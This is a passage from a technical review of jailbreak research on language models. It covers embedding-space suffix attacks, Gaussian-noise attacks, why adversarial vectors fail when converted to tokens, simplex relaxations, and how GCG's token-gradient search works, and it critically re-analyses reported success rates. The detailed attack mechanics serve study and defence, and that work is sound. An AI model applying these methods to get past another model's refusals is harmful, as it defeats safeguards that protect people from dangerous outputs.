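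- They started the suffix from a meaningful instruction. The original attack started from a row of x's, and the models tended to produce the target opening and then carry on with more x's.
- They generated a reply every five steps, 20 in all, and counted the attack as a success if any of them was harmful.

The first two changes raised the success rates to 57.2% and 51.7%, and adding the repeated replies raised both to 100%. Schwinn and Geisler did no further tuning. They also read 20 replies that the judge had marked as harmful and 20 that it had marked as safe. They found one mistake in the first group and three in the second, so the judge's mistakes probably didn't inflate the result.

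Repeated tries alone can't easily explain the whole increase. With no attack, the two defended models complied with 4.9% and 1.2% of requests. If tries are independent, 20 of them at these average rates would succeed on at most 63% and 21% of requests. Those limits apply when every request has the same chance, and the totals are lower if the chance is concentrated in a few requests. So the optimised vectors account for much of the increase, especially for Llama 3, and the repeated replies raised the attack's success from about half of the requests to all of them.

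Schwinn and Geisler call embedding-space attacks an unrealistically strong threat for closed models, whose users can't input vectors directly, and Zou and colleagues had described their own version in almost the same words. Schwinn and Geisler still consider the attack useful as a sanity check. In other fields, attackers with unlimited control over a continuous input almost always succeed, so a low success rate suggests a poor search rather than a strong defence.

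The original results already included a warning sign of this kind. Anyone who can input arbitrary vectors can also input the embeddings of any text, so the best embedding-space attack must do at least as well as the best text attack. But against Mistral with circuit breakers, the embedding-space attack succeeded 15.7% of the time, while PAIR, a text attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded 23.3% of the time. The embedding-space attack was therefore clearly not the best possible.

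The stronger attack is useless for ranking models because it also reached 100% on Llama 2, Vicuna and an undefended Mistral model. It no longer distinguishes models with circuit breakers from models without them. To compare models, a tester has to limit the attack, for example by restricting the size of the vectors, the number of tries or the computing time.

A newer defence, described by Easley and Farquhar (2026) in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, trains a model to represent a harmful request internally as if it were a similar request that leads to a harmless reply. An embedding-space attack succeeded on 95.3% of requests for the ordinary Gemma 2 9B, 93.7% with circuit breakers and 49.2% with the strongest version of the new defence. That is a real improvement against this attack, but a better search might raise the 49.2%, as Schwinn and Geisler's did the 15.7%.

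Easley and Farquhar also tested attackers who control only a fraction of each embedding's coordinates. Attackers who controlled one coordinate in 32 beat the ordinary model more often than attackers with full control beat the new defence. This fits the earlier result that attackers confined to a random subspace need a perturbation about √32, or 5.7, times larger, which is hardly an obstacle when the perturbation's size is unlimited.

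### Small optimised changes to the prompt's own vectors

Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking*, tested whether an attack can stay close to the original prompt. They used gradient descent to adjust the request's own embeddings, without adding vectors, to make a harmful opening to the model's reply more likely. The loss also penalized the squared distance from the original embeddings.

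This penalty was weak and set no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation. For a 50-token prompt with d = 4096, moving every coordinate by 0.03 would add only about 0.02 to the loss. The number and size of the steps were more restrictive, and together kept each coordinate from moving much further than 0.03. Changes of that size across all coordinates could still move each token's vector a distance of 1.9, as far as a typical token swap in the imaginary model of the previous section. But in all four models that Li and colleagues tested, every vector stayed closest in direction to its original token, so projection to tokens returned exactly the original request.

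The attack succeeded on 72% to 79% of the 520 requests in AdvBench, depending on the model, and on 38% to 50% of 320 requests from HarmBench. An attack counted as successful only if GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both judged its single final reply harmful. These results support the premise that a harmful vector exists near the prompt better than the unlimited attacks do. But the main comparison has no figures for unchanged prompts, so the models may have answered some of these requests anyway. The attack failed on all four models for 36% of the HarmBench requests.

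Li and colleagues present the unchanged text as an advantage for the attacker, since a defence that looks for strange suffixes would miss the attack. But it also means the attack can't be typed, because anyone who copies the visible text into a chat window sends only the original request.

They also ran the suffix attack from *Soft Prompt Threats* on HarmBench requests. It succeeded 39.4% of the time for Llama 2 and 33.4% for Vicuna, far below the 100% that Schwinn and colleagues originally reported for both models. The two set-ups differ in several ways, including the choice of requests. One obvious difference is that Schwinn and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of 20 replies was harmful.

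The number of tries also affects the comparison between the two attacks. Li and colleagues gave their own attack up to four runs per request and the competing attacks one run each. If a reply contained a stock refusal phrase, they ran their attack again with a longer target that led into a list or a titled document. The paper reports run-by-run results only for the refusal-phrase measure. By that measure, their attack on Llama 2 succeeded on 21.7% of AdvBench requests after one run and 59.6% after all four, compared with 40.6% for the suffix attack. After one run, it trailed the suffix attack on three of the four models. Its final lead was larger by the stricter two-judge measure, but it isn't clear how much of that lead would remain with one run each.

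Across all models and both sets of requests, both judges rated 63.6% of the replies harmful. Another 19.0% contained no refusal phrase but were harmless. In one of these, the optimiser obtained its target opening, an agreement to explain how to make a bomb, but the model then listed flour, water, salt and baking powder.

### Random noise

In October 2026, Dubey and colleagues reported that an attacker doesn't need gradients. They added independent Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the prompt's embeddings, let the model reply as usual, and repeated this with fresh noise. They tested six open-weight models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Claude Opus 4.6 classified the replies, and the researchers read every reply it marked as unsafe.

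With the noise, every model eventually gave an unsafe reply to each of the 100 requests. Unchanged prompts also got 20 draws per request, so comparing the first two columns is fair.

| Model | Unchanged prompt, 20 draws | With noise, 20 draws | Average draws until success | Implied success rate per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 1.8 | at least 56% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13% | 93% | 9.0 | at least 11% |
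| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 100% | 1.7 | at least 58% |
| GLM-4-9B | 56% | 100% | 1.4 | at least 73% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 97% | 100% | 1.7 | at least 59% |
| Mistral-7B | 99% | 100% | 1.6 | at least 63% |

The last column follows from the one before it. If a request succeeds with probability p on each draw, it takes 1/p draws on average. When p varies between requests, the average of 1/p is at least 1 divided by the average p, so the average p is at least 1 divided by the average number of draws. The values are estimates because there were only 100 requests per model.

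The 100% figures are much less informative for some models than for others. SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-7B gave an unsafe reply to nearly every request without any noise, so they had hardly any refusals to break. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 100% only because its last seven requests received more draws, up to 160 each, while the unchanged prompts received at most 20. The strongest result is for Llama-3.1-8B, where noise raised the success rate from 8% to 100% with the same number of draws.

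The noise was usually large. Dubey and colleagues tried several noise levels on a sample of harmful requests for each model and used the level that produced the most unsafe replies. The chosen noise ranged from 6% to 240% of the length of the embeddings. The lowest level was for SmolLM3-3B, which rarely refused even without noise. For the four models that refused a fair share of requests, the level was at least 39%, and for two of them it was more than 200%. Random perturbations have much lower gains than optimised ones, so an attacker who relies on noise needs a lot of it.

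Even so, by the calculation in the previous section, noise would probably have to be about nine times as long as the embeddings to turn one token into another. That may be why the models still understood the requests, a result Dubey and colleagues found remarkable.

They also conclude that noise works better than five other attacks, including the suffix attack from *Soft Prompt Threats*, which succeeded on 81% of requests on average. But that attack wasn't working properly on Mistral-7B, where it scored 70% and the unchanged prompt scored 99%. An optimiser free to choose any vectors could at least have produced the same ones as the noise. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that noise is the better method.

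Some of the successes were also fairly mild. Dubey and colleagues list eight cases in which only noise worked, and seven of them are requests for personalised medical treatment plans or investment recommendations. They mention far more serious requests too, including one about planning a school shooting.

### One harmful reply in many draws

An attacker who tries many noisy copies of a request can succeed often even if each copy rarely gets a harmful reply. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to each copy with probability 5%. By the earlier formula for repeated tries, an attacker with 20 copies succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and an attacker with 160 copies succeeds over 99.9% of the time. Testers would therefore report that this model is 95% safe if they averaged over single copies, but that attacks succeed about 64% of the time if they counted any harmful reply in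 20 copies as a success.

This helps explain why other researchers find that safety survives random noise. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B stayed at least 90% safe on average with noise in its weights, so up to 10% of its replies could be harmful. At 10% per draw, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 20 draws is 88%. Dubey and colleagues' figures imply a rate of at least 11% per draw for Qwen2.5-1.5B with noise in the embeddings. The models and the noise differ, but a model reported as 90% safe per reply could behave almost the same as one reported as 93% jailbroken over repeated draws.

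An average also doesn't show how failures are distributed across requests. Suppose 5% of all draws are harmful. If every request fails on 5% of its draws, 20 draws per request break 64% of the requests. If 5% of the requests fail on every draw and the rest never fail, 20 draws per request break only 5%. A tester has to record the failure rate for each request to tell which case is closer.

Repeated draws don't explain the results for the other five models, because more than half of their noisy draws succeeded on average. For Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely complied without noise, this is a collapse in safety. It doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, because they also found that performance collapses once the noise is large enough, and Dubey and colleagues deliberately searched for the most harmful noise level. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, by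 Shahani and Scheutz (2025), reports an effect between these two. Adding Gaussian noise to the activations inside several open-weight models raised the rate of harmful output by up to 27%.

Random noise can also be a defence. In *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models*, Hase, Rashid and colleagues (2025) add noise to copies of the embeddings and combine the results each time the model picks a token. They report a better balance between robustness and usefulness than earlier defences achieved. An attacker tries many random draws and keeps the worst reply, while this defence follows the result that most copies give. If each of 11 copies independently has a 5% chance of favouring a harmful reply, a majority will do so about six times in a million. If the chance is above one half, as for most of the models in the table, a majority vote makes things worse. The defence therefore depends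 on keeping the noise well below the level that an attacker would choose.

Repeatedly sampling answers to unchanged prompts also works well for recovering forgotten knowledge. Schwinn and colleagues studied a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. It answered 3.6% of questions about the books correctly, compared with 34.5% for the original model. The best embedding-space attack raised this to 30.9%, but drawing 100 random answers to each unchanged question, and counting the question as correct if any answer was right, gave 27.8%. Combining the attack with random sampling gave 38.2%, which is more than the original model scored with one answer per question. These results help show whether information has really gone, but comparing them only with the 3.6% score overstates what the attack adds.

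### What the attacker gains with and without the weights

Refusals are a weak barrier against people who can run an open-weight model themselves. In tests by Schwinn and colleagues, optimised vectors got past refusals for every request within seconds. Dubey and colleagues typically got an unsafe reply within a minute on a single graphics processor, without any optimisation. The models in these experiments are mostly small and several are old, so the exact rates may not apply to the best current open-weight models. But a developer who publishes weights should assume that users can get past the refusals, particularly since they can also retrain the model.

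The user of a text interface can't change input vectors directly, although image input gives some indirect control. For text, the experiments support only the first premise of the argument from vector attacks to jailbreaks, which is that a harmful vector exists near the prompt. Most of that support comes from Li and colleagues, because the other attacks used vectors of unlimited size or large amounts of noise. None of these success rates estimates how often a text attack would work.

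One experiment used an embedding-space attack to produce jailbreak prompts that anyone can type. Schwinn and colleagues used a suffix of free vectors to stop Llama 2 from refusing, then asked it to write the prompts in ordinary language, which it normally declines to do. With 200 prompts for each harmful request, at least one worked for 43.6% of the requests. If every prompt had the same chance of working, a chance of about 0.3% would be enough to produce that figure. The adversarial vectors were never converted into text. They only kept Llama 2 from refusing to write the prompts, and any capable model without refusals could have written them instead.

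## Why adversarial vectors rarely survive conversion into text

An attacker who can only enter text can use a harmful vector only if some sequence of tokens has the same effect. The obvious way to find one, projection to tokens, replaces each optimised vector with the nearest embedding in the vocabulary. In published tests, the attack usually stops working after this replacement. That could mean that no suitable text exists, or only that suitable text uses tokens other than the nearest ones.

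### How much one vector can control

A vector gives an attacker far more freedom than a token does. Fort measured the difference in 2023 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which are small and old by today's standards. Fort chose random context tokens and random target tokens, then adjusted the embeddings of the first few context tokens, with no limit on the size of the changes, until greedy decoding produced exactly the target.

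In Pythia-70M, which has 70 million parameters and d = 512, controlling a single vector could dictate about 24 output tokens, the length at which half of the attempts succeeded. This length grew roughly in proportion to the number of vectors under attack. It stayed about the same when up to 100 random tokens separated the vector from the reply.

Fort then attacked the same model by replacing tokens. Starting at the beginning of a 40-token context, Fort tried the whole vocabulary at one position at a time and kept the best token. Forcing one output token took about 12 replacements, forcing two took 17 and forcing four took 33. Fort's weighted average is about 8 input tokens per output token, so one unconstrained vector controlled as much output as about 200 tokens.

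Fort explains this by counting the bits that the attacker controls. In Pythia-70M, a token is worth log₂V = 15.6 bits, where V = 50,304 is the size of the vocabulary, and a vector of d numbers with p bits each is worth dp = 512 × 16 = 8192. If one vector fixes κ output tokens, the number of input bits spent per output bit is

χ = dp / (κ log₂V)

For Pythia-70M this gives 8192 / (24.2 × 15.6), or about 21.7, compared with 8.3 for token replacement. These values differ by a factor of 2.6, although Fort says in the introduction that the two kinds of attack are within a factor of two of each other. The values are still close, given that the attacks differ in strength by a factor of 200. Fort concludes that an attack's strength depends mostly on how many bits the attacker controls, and that tokenization is a powerful defence because it leaves the attacker so few.

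How closely the two figures match depends on p, though. Fort set p to 16 bits, the models' storage precision, although they may not use all of it. Since χ is proportional to p, the figures would match exactly at about 6 bits per number and differ by a factor of more than 5 at 32 bits. The experiment doesn't show which value of p is right.

A later experiment gives a better idea of how much of a vector's capacity a model can use. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) optimised single input vectors so that a model would reproduce a chosen text from each one. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced 1,568 tokens of a book or 792 tokens of random words from one vector, with at least 99% of tokens correct. By Fort's method of counting, a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers could specify up to about 3,860 tokens.

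Kuratov and colleagues also measured how much the vector reduced the model's uncertainty about the text. For random words the reduction was about 4,500 bits, which is 7% of the vector's 65,536 bits, or about one bit per coordinate. Both experiments covered Pythia-160M and gave similar values for it, 0.65 bits per coordinate for Kuratov and colleagues' random words and 0.74 for Fort's random tokens. So 16 bits is far too high an estimate of usable precision. But using one bit in Fort's formula instead would be nearly circular, because that value comes from measuring how much of the output the vector controls.

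Under greedy decoding, each prompt leads to one reply, so an attacker who can choose k tokens can obtain at most Vᵏ different replies, where V is the vocabulary size. Replacing one token can therefore produce at most V of the V²⁴ possible 24-token continuations. An attacker limited to one token can't produce nearly all of the continuations that a free vector can force, however good the search.

A jailbreak is much less demanding than forcing one exact reply, because any of an enormous number of wordings would count as a harmful answer. Suppose that one in a million random suffixes made a model comply with some request. An attacker would have to try about a million suffixes, and Pythia's vocabulary allows 2.5 billion suffixes of just two tokens. The number of input tokens needed per output token can also be lower than Fort's 8. A chat model that complies with a request to repeat a passage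 needs only about one. The bit-counting argument therefore explains why one token can rarely replace one vector, but it doesn't show that text jailbreaks are rare.

### A vector that keeps a model from finishing

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, tested conversion into text directly. Their attack aims to waste computing time rather than elicit a harmful answer. They optimised one vector to make a reasoning model likely to start each new step with a word of hesitation such as "Wait", and placed that same vector in front of every problem.

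The vector was tested on R1-Llama, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, using 50 school maths problems and a limit of 4,000 tokens per answer. Without the vector, the model used 921 tokens on average and reached the limit on one problem. With the vector, it reached the limit on all 50.

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the vector with its nearest token, the attack loss typically returned to about its level before optimisation. They measured this loss on ten test problems. It tracks the probability of hesitating rather than the length of the answer, but there is little reason to expect long answers when the loss has returned fully to its original level.

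One proposed explanation is that the projection error (the distance from the optimised vector to the token that replaces it) is larger than the change the vector can undergo and still work. Proponents of this explanation support it with three tests.

The first test moves along a straight line between two separately optimised vectors, e₁ and e₂. At a fraction α of the way, the input is (1 − α)e₁ + αe₂. The loss was low near both ends and fairly stable around them, so each vector could move some distance towards the other and still work. Replacing each point on the line with its nearest token gave a high loss everywhere.

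This shows that the failure wasn't specific to one vector. It is weaker evidence about tolerance, because the line runs between two successful vectors rather than toward a token. The projected points may also have covered only a few different tokens, since many points along the line can share the same nearest token.

Checking the nearest token tests only one of the 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Because the attack uses only one position, it would be practical to test every token directly and settle whether any single one has the effect. Computing the loss for each token on ten test problems would take about 1.3 million passes through the model.

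### Tolerance to noise and the direction of a token

In the second test, Zhang and colleagues tried to make the vector more tolerant of changes by adding fresh Gaussian noise to it at every optimisation step. Only a vector that worked despite the noise could then reach a low loss. The optimisation still succeeded when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 per coordinate, ten times the spread of the model's own embedding entries (about 0.02). But the attack failed again when the vector was converted to a token.

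This seems at first to contradict their explanation. Noise of 0.2 in each of 4096 coordinates has a total length of about 12.8. If the embedding entries are roughly independent, a typical token embedding has a length of only 1.3, and two typical tokens are 1.8 apart. The vector could therefore move about seven times that distance in a random direction and still work.

How much an adversarial vector can change and still work depends on the direction of the change. Suppose an attack adds a vector of length 10 to a token's embedding, along a direction w, and works as long as at least half of that length remains. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per coordinate has a length of 12.8, but its component along w is typically only 0.2, so it barely affects the attack. Projecting back to the original token is a smaller change, of length 10, but it removes the attack completely because it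 subtracts the whole vector.

In practice, the nearest token may not be the one where the optimiser started. But projection always moves the vector to the embedding of an actual token, where the model probably behaves normally, so the direction of the move is far from random.

The formula for randomised smoothing shows that tolerance to random noise guarantees only a small tolerance to shifts in every direction. If the attack works on 90% of noisy copies with a standard deviation of 0.2, it provably still works on more than half of the noisy copies after any shift of up to 0.2 × 1.28, or about 0.26. That is about a seventh of the distance between two typical tokens. The attack could therefore tolerate random changes of size 12.8 but worst-case changes of only 0.26.

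The claim that the projection error exceeds the vector's tolerance is therefore either trivial or unproven, depending on what tolerance means. If it means how far the vector can move towards its nearest token before it stops working, the claim only restates that the vector fails after projection. If it means how much random noise the vector can withstand, the claim requires a projection error of more than about 12.8. Measuring the loss at several points on the way to the nearest token, and after random moves of the same length, would separate the effect of direction from that of distance.

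Distance could still matter, because training with noise may itself drive the vector away from the tokens. Normalisation inside the model makes noise of a fixed size affect a long vector less than a short one. The optimiser could have made the vector very long, since its steps were large enough to move each coordinate by about 1 in total, or fifty times the spread of the embedding entries. Such a vector would tolerate plenty of noise and be far from every token. Miyato and colleagues rescaled their word embeddings to prevent the same problem in their classifier.

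Zhang and colleagues also suspected that the vector had moved too far away, so in a third test they replaced it with its nearest token every few hundred steps and then carried on optimising. Each time, the loss jumped and then came down again, and the jumps did not get smaller over time. The result was similar with three distance measures, whether or not they first reduced the number of dimensions. With ten vectors instead of one, the loss recovered faster after each replacement, but the jumps remained large.

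There is little reason to expect the jumps to have shrunk, because nothing rewarded the optimiser for staying close to a token between projections. It could move just as far from the vocabulary each time.

### Text that doesn't match what the vectors do

Projection can also fail because the nearest text may be unrelated to the vectors' effect, as Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Prompt Waywardness*. They hypothesize that for any task and any chosen text, some sequence of vectors projects to exactly that text yet makes the model do the task almost as well as the best sequence of the same length.

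Geometry partly explains why adversarial vectors rarely survive conversion into text. Any change too small to move a vector closer to another token leaves the projected text unchanged, so infinitely many vectors project to the same text. Geometry alone doesn't show how those vectors affect the model, which Khashabi and colleagues tested experimentally.

The researchers used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and five classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive. They also collected 62 texts irrelevant to these tasks, about half of them instructions for other tasks and the rest random sentences. For each combination of task and text, they started from the text's embeddings and optimised them to do the task, with a penalty on the squared distance from the starting point.

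On film reviews, vectors that had to stay near a chosen text had an average accuracy of 91.9%, compared with 92.4% for vectors without that constraint. The projected text shared 98% of its words with the chosen text. The worst result was on sorting questions by answer type, where accuracy fell from 88% to 86% and the overlap was 86%. In one example, vectors that sorted news stories by topic with 89% accuracy projected exactly to an instruction about drawing a conclusion from two facts.

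Vectors that projected to a correct description of the task did no better than vectors that projected to irrelevant text. In larger models, vectors could project to unrelated text with less loss of accuracy. On film reviews, the loss was 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% in the largest. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that model depth is responsible, because many layers can turn a small difference at the input into a large one later.

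The hypothesis covers texts of any length, but the results were much worse for very short ones. With only four tokens, the overlap with the chosen text was below 60%. A projection can also still contain a hint of what the vectors do, because the words that changed were not always random. In a film review task, the phrase "passive sheep" at the end of one sentence became "terrible sheep", and "terrible" also appeared in the middle of a piece of computer code.

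The jailbreak vectors of Li and colleagues are wayward in the same way, since they projected back exactly to the original requests. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports that single gradient steps of size 0.1 also changed no tokens after projection on any of its six tasks.

Waywardness means that the text nearest to a vector is a poor translation of it, but a good translation may still exist. For example, a plain English instruction can get a language model to classify film reviews, even though Khashabi and colleagues' vectors for that task could project to computer code. Similarly, if a jailbreak vector projects to the original request, a quite different prompt might still work.

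### Keeping the search close to real tokens

A better approach accounts for the vocabulary throughout the search. A continuous relaxation does this by replacing the choice of one token with weights over all tokens, which an attacker can adjust with gradients.

*Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) gives the model a weighted average of the token embeddings at each position. The weights must be at least zero and add up to 1. The allowed sets of weights form a shape called a simplex, whose corners are the single tokens. Because no weight can be negative, the search can't reach most of the vectors that an unconstrained optimiser could choose.

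A gradient step can break these rules, so a simplex projection then moves the weights to the nearest allowed set. For example, a step might give three tokens weights of 0.7, 0.5 and −0.1. The projection subtracts 0.1 from each of the first two and sets the third to zero, which gives 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Small weights tend to become zero this way, so most of the vocabulary drops out.

An entropy projection then pushes the remaining weights towards a single token by limiting their Gini index, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. The index is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for two tokens with equal weights. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have an index of 0.48. If the limit is 0.32, the projection changes them to 0.8 and 0.2.

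After every step, the method also takes the token with the largest weight at each position, measures the loss of the resulting text, and keeps the best text found so far. A mixture of tokens therefore counts as a success only if the text taken from it also works.

On Vicuna-7B, Geisler and colleagues found that this method had succeeded on 87% of requests after 60 seconds per request, compared with 83% for GCG, a token search, and 40% for an older relaxation. The older relaxation draws random samples that resemble single tokens, but doesn't push the weights behind them towards one token.

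These numbers probably overstate how often the model gave harmful help, because the test checked replies for stock phrases. Geisler and colleagues had also tuned their method on Vicuna using 50 of the requests.

The entropy projection seems to matter less than the simplex projection. The average loss on Vicuna was 0.078 with the entropy projection and 0.085 without it, with standard errors of about 0.01. In one example on another model, the two projections together narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about 10. Even so, the search could go many steps without finding a better real text, and Geisler and colleagues conclude that working text is much harder to find than working mixtures.

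### How often the converted text works

In *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, Jacob Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024) kept the suffix as free vectors during optimisation but added a penalty to the loss that pulls each vector towards the average of all token embeddings, which is close to zero. After optimisation, they replaced each vector with its nearest token.

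The penalty keeps the vectors from becoming very long, but it can't bring them close to a token. If embedding entries are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average embedding is about 1.3 away from a typical token. Conversion still has to move each vector a long way, so the method's success is further evidence that the size of the projection error alone doesn't determine whether a vector survives conversion.

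Jacob Chacko and colleagues tested 200 harmful requests on five models. They counted an attack as successful only if one judge model marked the reply as harmful and a second gave it a high harm score. The first column of results is for the free vectors of Schwinn and colleagues, converted to tokens in the same way.

| Model | Free vectors, converted | Simplex method, re-implemented | Token search (GCG) | Regularised relaxation |
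|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5% | 7% | 10% | 31.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14% | 18.5% | 21% | 48% |
| Falcon-7B | 13% | 19% | 45.5% | 45.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 24.5% | 38.5% | 45% | 60.5% |
| MPT-7B | 17% | 22.5% | 42% | 42% |

Free vectors lose most of their effectiveness when converted into text. Before conversion, Schwinn and colleagues' attack had succeeded on every HarmBench request for Llama 2, though with 20 tries per request and a different judge. After conversion, it succeeded on 5% of the requests in this test. Regularised relaxation did much better on every model and at least matched the token search, so having to convert vectors into text makes an attack harder but does not prevent it.

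The suffix may not have caused some of these successes. The comparison doesn't include unchanged requests, and Mistral-7B in particular complies with many harmful requests without any attack. The results for Llama 2, which refuses more reliably, are better evidence that the converted text had an effect.

The penalty also explains only part of the improvement. On Llama 2, Jacob Chacko and colleagues' method succeeded on 31.5% of requests with the penalty and 26.5% without it, while Schwinn and colleagues' vectors succeeded on 5%. Most of the gain must therefore come from other differences in the optimisation. The penalty made a much larger difference on Vicuna, where it raised the success rate from 17.5% to 48%.

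The table is also a poor guide to how the simplex method compares with the others, because every method got 250 steps and a step takes much longer in some methods than in others. In the original tests, the simplex method took about 1,700 steps in the 60 seconds it needed to reach 87%, while GCG took about 18 to reach 83%. Giving both the same number of steps therefore gives GCG far more computing time. The change of judge also accounts for a large part of the difference between the original results and the table. GCG's rate on Vicuna was 83% after those 18 steps when judged by stock phrases, but only 21% after 250 steps under the stricter test.

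An attacker can also try a text attack on models whose weights they have never seen, which isn't possible with a free vector if the model accepts only text. Jacob Chacko and colleagues optimised suffixes for Llama 2 and then tested them on other models. The suffixes succeeded on 35% of requests to Mistral-7B, 19.5% to Vicuna and about 10% to the other two models. Without results for the same requests with no suffix, it isn't clear how much the suffixes contributed.

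More recent results are just as uneven. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) used a simplex relaxation to search for real tokens that raise the scores given by process reward models, which score the individual steps of a worked solution. For one model, adding 100 tokens raised the score from 0.237 to 0.954, and the same tokens worked almost as well on a different set of maths problems. For another, the best result was a rise from 0.287 to 0.352. For a third, a Qwen model, 100 optimised tokens lowered the score from 0.658 to 0.437.

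## How far gradients help in searching for adversarial tokens

An attacker can search directly among tokens instead of optimising vectors and converting them into text. A gradient can guide this search because it estimates, with little compute, how each token replacement would change the attack loss. For the search to produce jailbreaks, it must be able to find suitable text, and a lower attack loss must mean a harmful answer.

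### The token gradient

Suppose a prompt has token a at some position, with embedding eₐ, and let g be the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the vector at that position. Replacing a with another token b changes the vector by e_b − eₐ. By the first-order expansion, the loss then changes by about

g · (e_b − eₐ)

The token gradient estimates how much the loss would change if one token replaced another. If it is negative, the replacement should lower the loss. One forward and one backward pass give g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the input embedding, at every position. Multiplying each g by the embedding matrix gives the estimate for every token in the vocabulary. For a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, that is about 2.6 million estimates. Computing the actual loss would take a separate forward pass for each replacement.

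Many papers describe the same quantity as a gradient with respect to a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per vocabulary token that is 1 for the chosen token and 0 for the rest. The gradient's entry for candidate b is g · e_b, without the term for the current token. That term is the same for all candidates at one position, so omitting it doesn't affect their ranking, but it can affect comparisons between positions.

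The estimate comes from HotFlip, a 2018 method by Ebrahimi and colleagues for attacking text classifiers. It also has uses beyond jailbreaks. For example, *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses it to choose which tokens to change in one model's written reasoning so that another model trained on it learns less.

### How wrong the estimate can be

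The estimate assumes that the slope of the loss is constant from eₐ to e_b. Let K be the largest curvature on the straight line between them, meaning the fastest rate at which the slope changes with distance. After a distance t, the slope differs from its starting value by at most Kt. Adding up these differences over the full distance r gives a maximum error of ½Kr².

In the imaginary model used earlier, two typical tokens are 1.8 apart. If K = 1, the error can be as large as ½ × 1.8², or about 1.6. A replacement that should lower the loss by 0.5 could therefore lower it by 2.1 or raise it by 1.1, so even the direction of the change is uncertain. A perturbation of length 0.19 in the same direction has a predicted gain of 0.053 and a maximum error of 0.018, so it is certain to help. This is why gradients work well for small embedding perturbations and much less well for token swaps. (The value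 K = 1 is only an illustration, and the typical error may be far below the maximum.)

The token embeddings are also poorly aligned with the gradient. In the same model, each embedding has a component of about 0.02 along the gradient, and the largest component among 128,000 tokens is only about 0.1. Even the best-ranked replacement therefore moves the vector only about 0.1 along the gradient, out of a total of 1.8. Almost all the movement is at right angles to the gradient, where the first-order estimate predicts no change but curvature can cause one.

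### Estimate first, then measure

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), published in 2023, uses the token gradient only to make a shortlist. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*, describe how it works. The attacker adds a suffix to a harmful request and tries to make an affirmative target opening more likely. In each round, the attacker:

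1. computes the gradient and shortlists the tokens with the best estimates at each position;
2. builds several hundred candidate suffixes, each with one token replaced by a random choice from the shortlist;
3. runs the model on every candidate and keeps the one with the lowest true loss.

Zhao and colleagues stress that the gradient predicts the resulting loss inaccurately, which is why the third step is necessary. A bad estimate mostly wastes a measurement. Measurements take up nearly all the computing time because they require hundreds of forward passes per round, while the gradient requires only one backward pass.

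The search can also work with approximate measurements of the candidates. Zhao and colleagues used the much smaller GPT-2 to discard unpromising candidates before running Llama 2 on the rest. They discarded more when the two models ranked a small sample of candidates similarly. Each round became 3.5 times faster, and the success rate on 100 requests rose from 69% to 81%. They counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success. They suspect that the randomness this method added helped keep the search from getting stuck.

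### Where the successful replacements rank

An accurate token gradient would rank the most helpful replacements first. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) tested this on a task other than jailbreaking. It searched for text that strongly activates a chosen direction inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model, to find out what the direction represents.

They took prompts from earlier GCG runs on 50 such directions, generated new replacements from the 1,024 best-ranked tokens, and recorded which ones raised the activation. These successful replacements were spread almost evenly over the 1,024 ranks, but the largest improvements came disproportionately from the top ranks.

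The ranking is still informative despite the even spread. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the whole shortlist is the top 0.4%. When Cardoso and colleagues drew tokens at random from the full vocabulary, improvements were more common among the better-ranked ones. The estimate can therefore separate good groups of tokens from bad ones, but it can hardly order the tokens within a good group. It also systematically underestimated some useful tokens, mostly punctuation and formatting.

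GCG beat a gradient-free beam search on 56.4% of 486 directions, a small advantage. GCG did better on the model's early layers, and the beam search did better on the late ones. GCG runs from the same starting prompt reached quite different activations, with a median spread equal to 20% of the highest activation found in ordinary text.

A jailbreak may be easier to find than these prompts, because many different wordings could break a refusal, while some directions respond to just one word. The exact figures therefore may not apply to jailbreaks, but both searches rank tokens by the same first-order estimate and make jumps of the same size.

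### Direction and step length

One cause of poor rankings is that the token gradient combines distance and direction. It is the product of the length of g, the distance between the tokens, and the cosine of the angle between the move and g. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *TAO-Attack* that a token can therefore rank highly because it is far away, even if it lies in a poor direction.

Suppose the gradient has length 1. Token A is 3 away, and the cosine between its move and the downhill direction is 0.2, so its predicted gain is 0.6. Token B is 1 away with a cosine of 0.5, so its predicted gain is 0.5. Ranking by the token gradient puts A first. But at K = 1, the error can reach 4.5 for A and only 0.5 for B, so switching to A could raise the loss by as much as 3.9, while switching to B cannot raise it.

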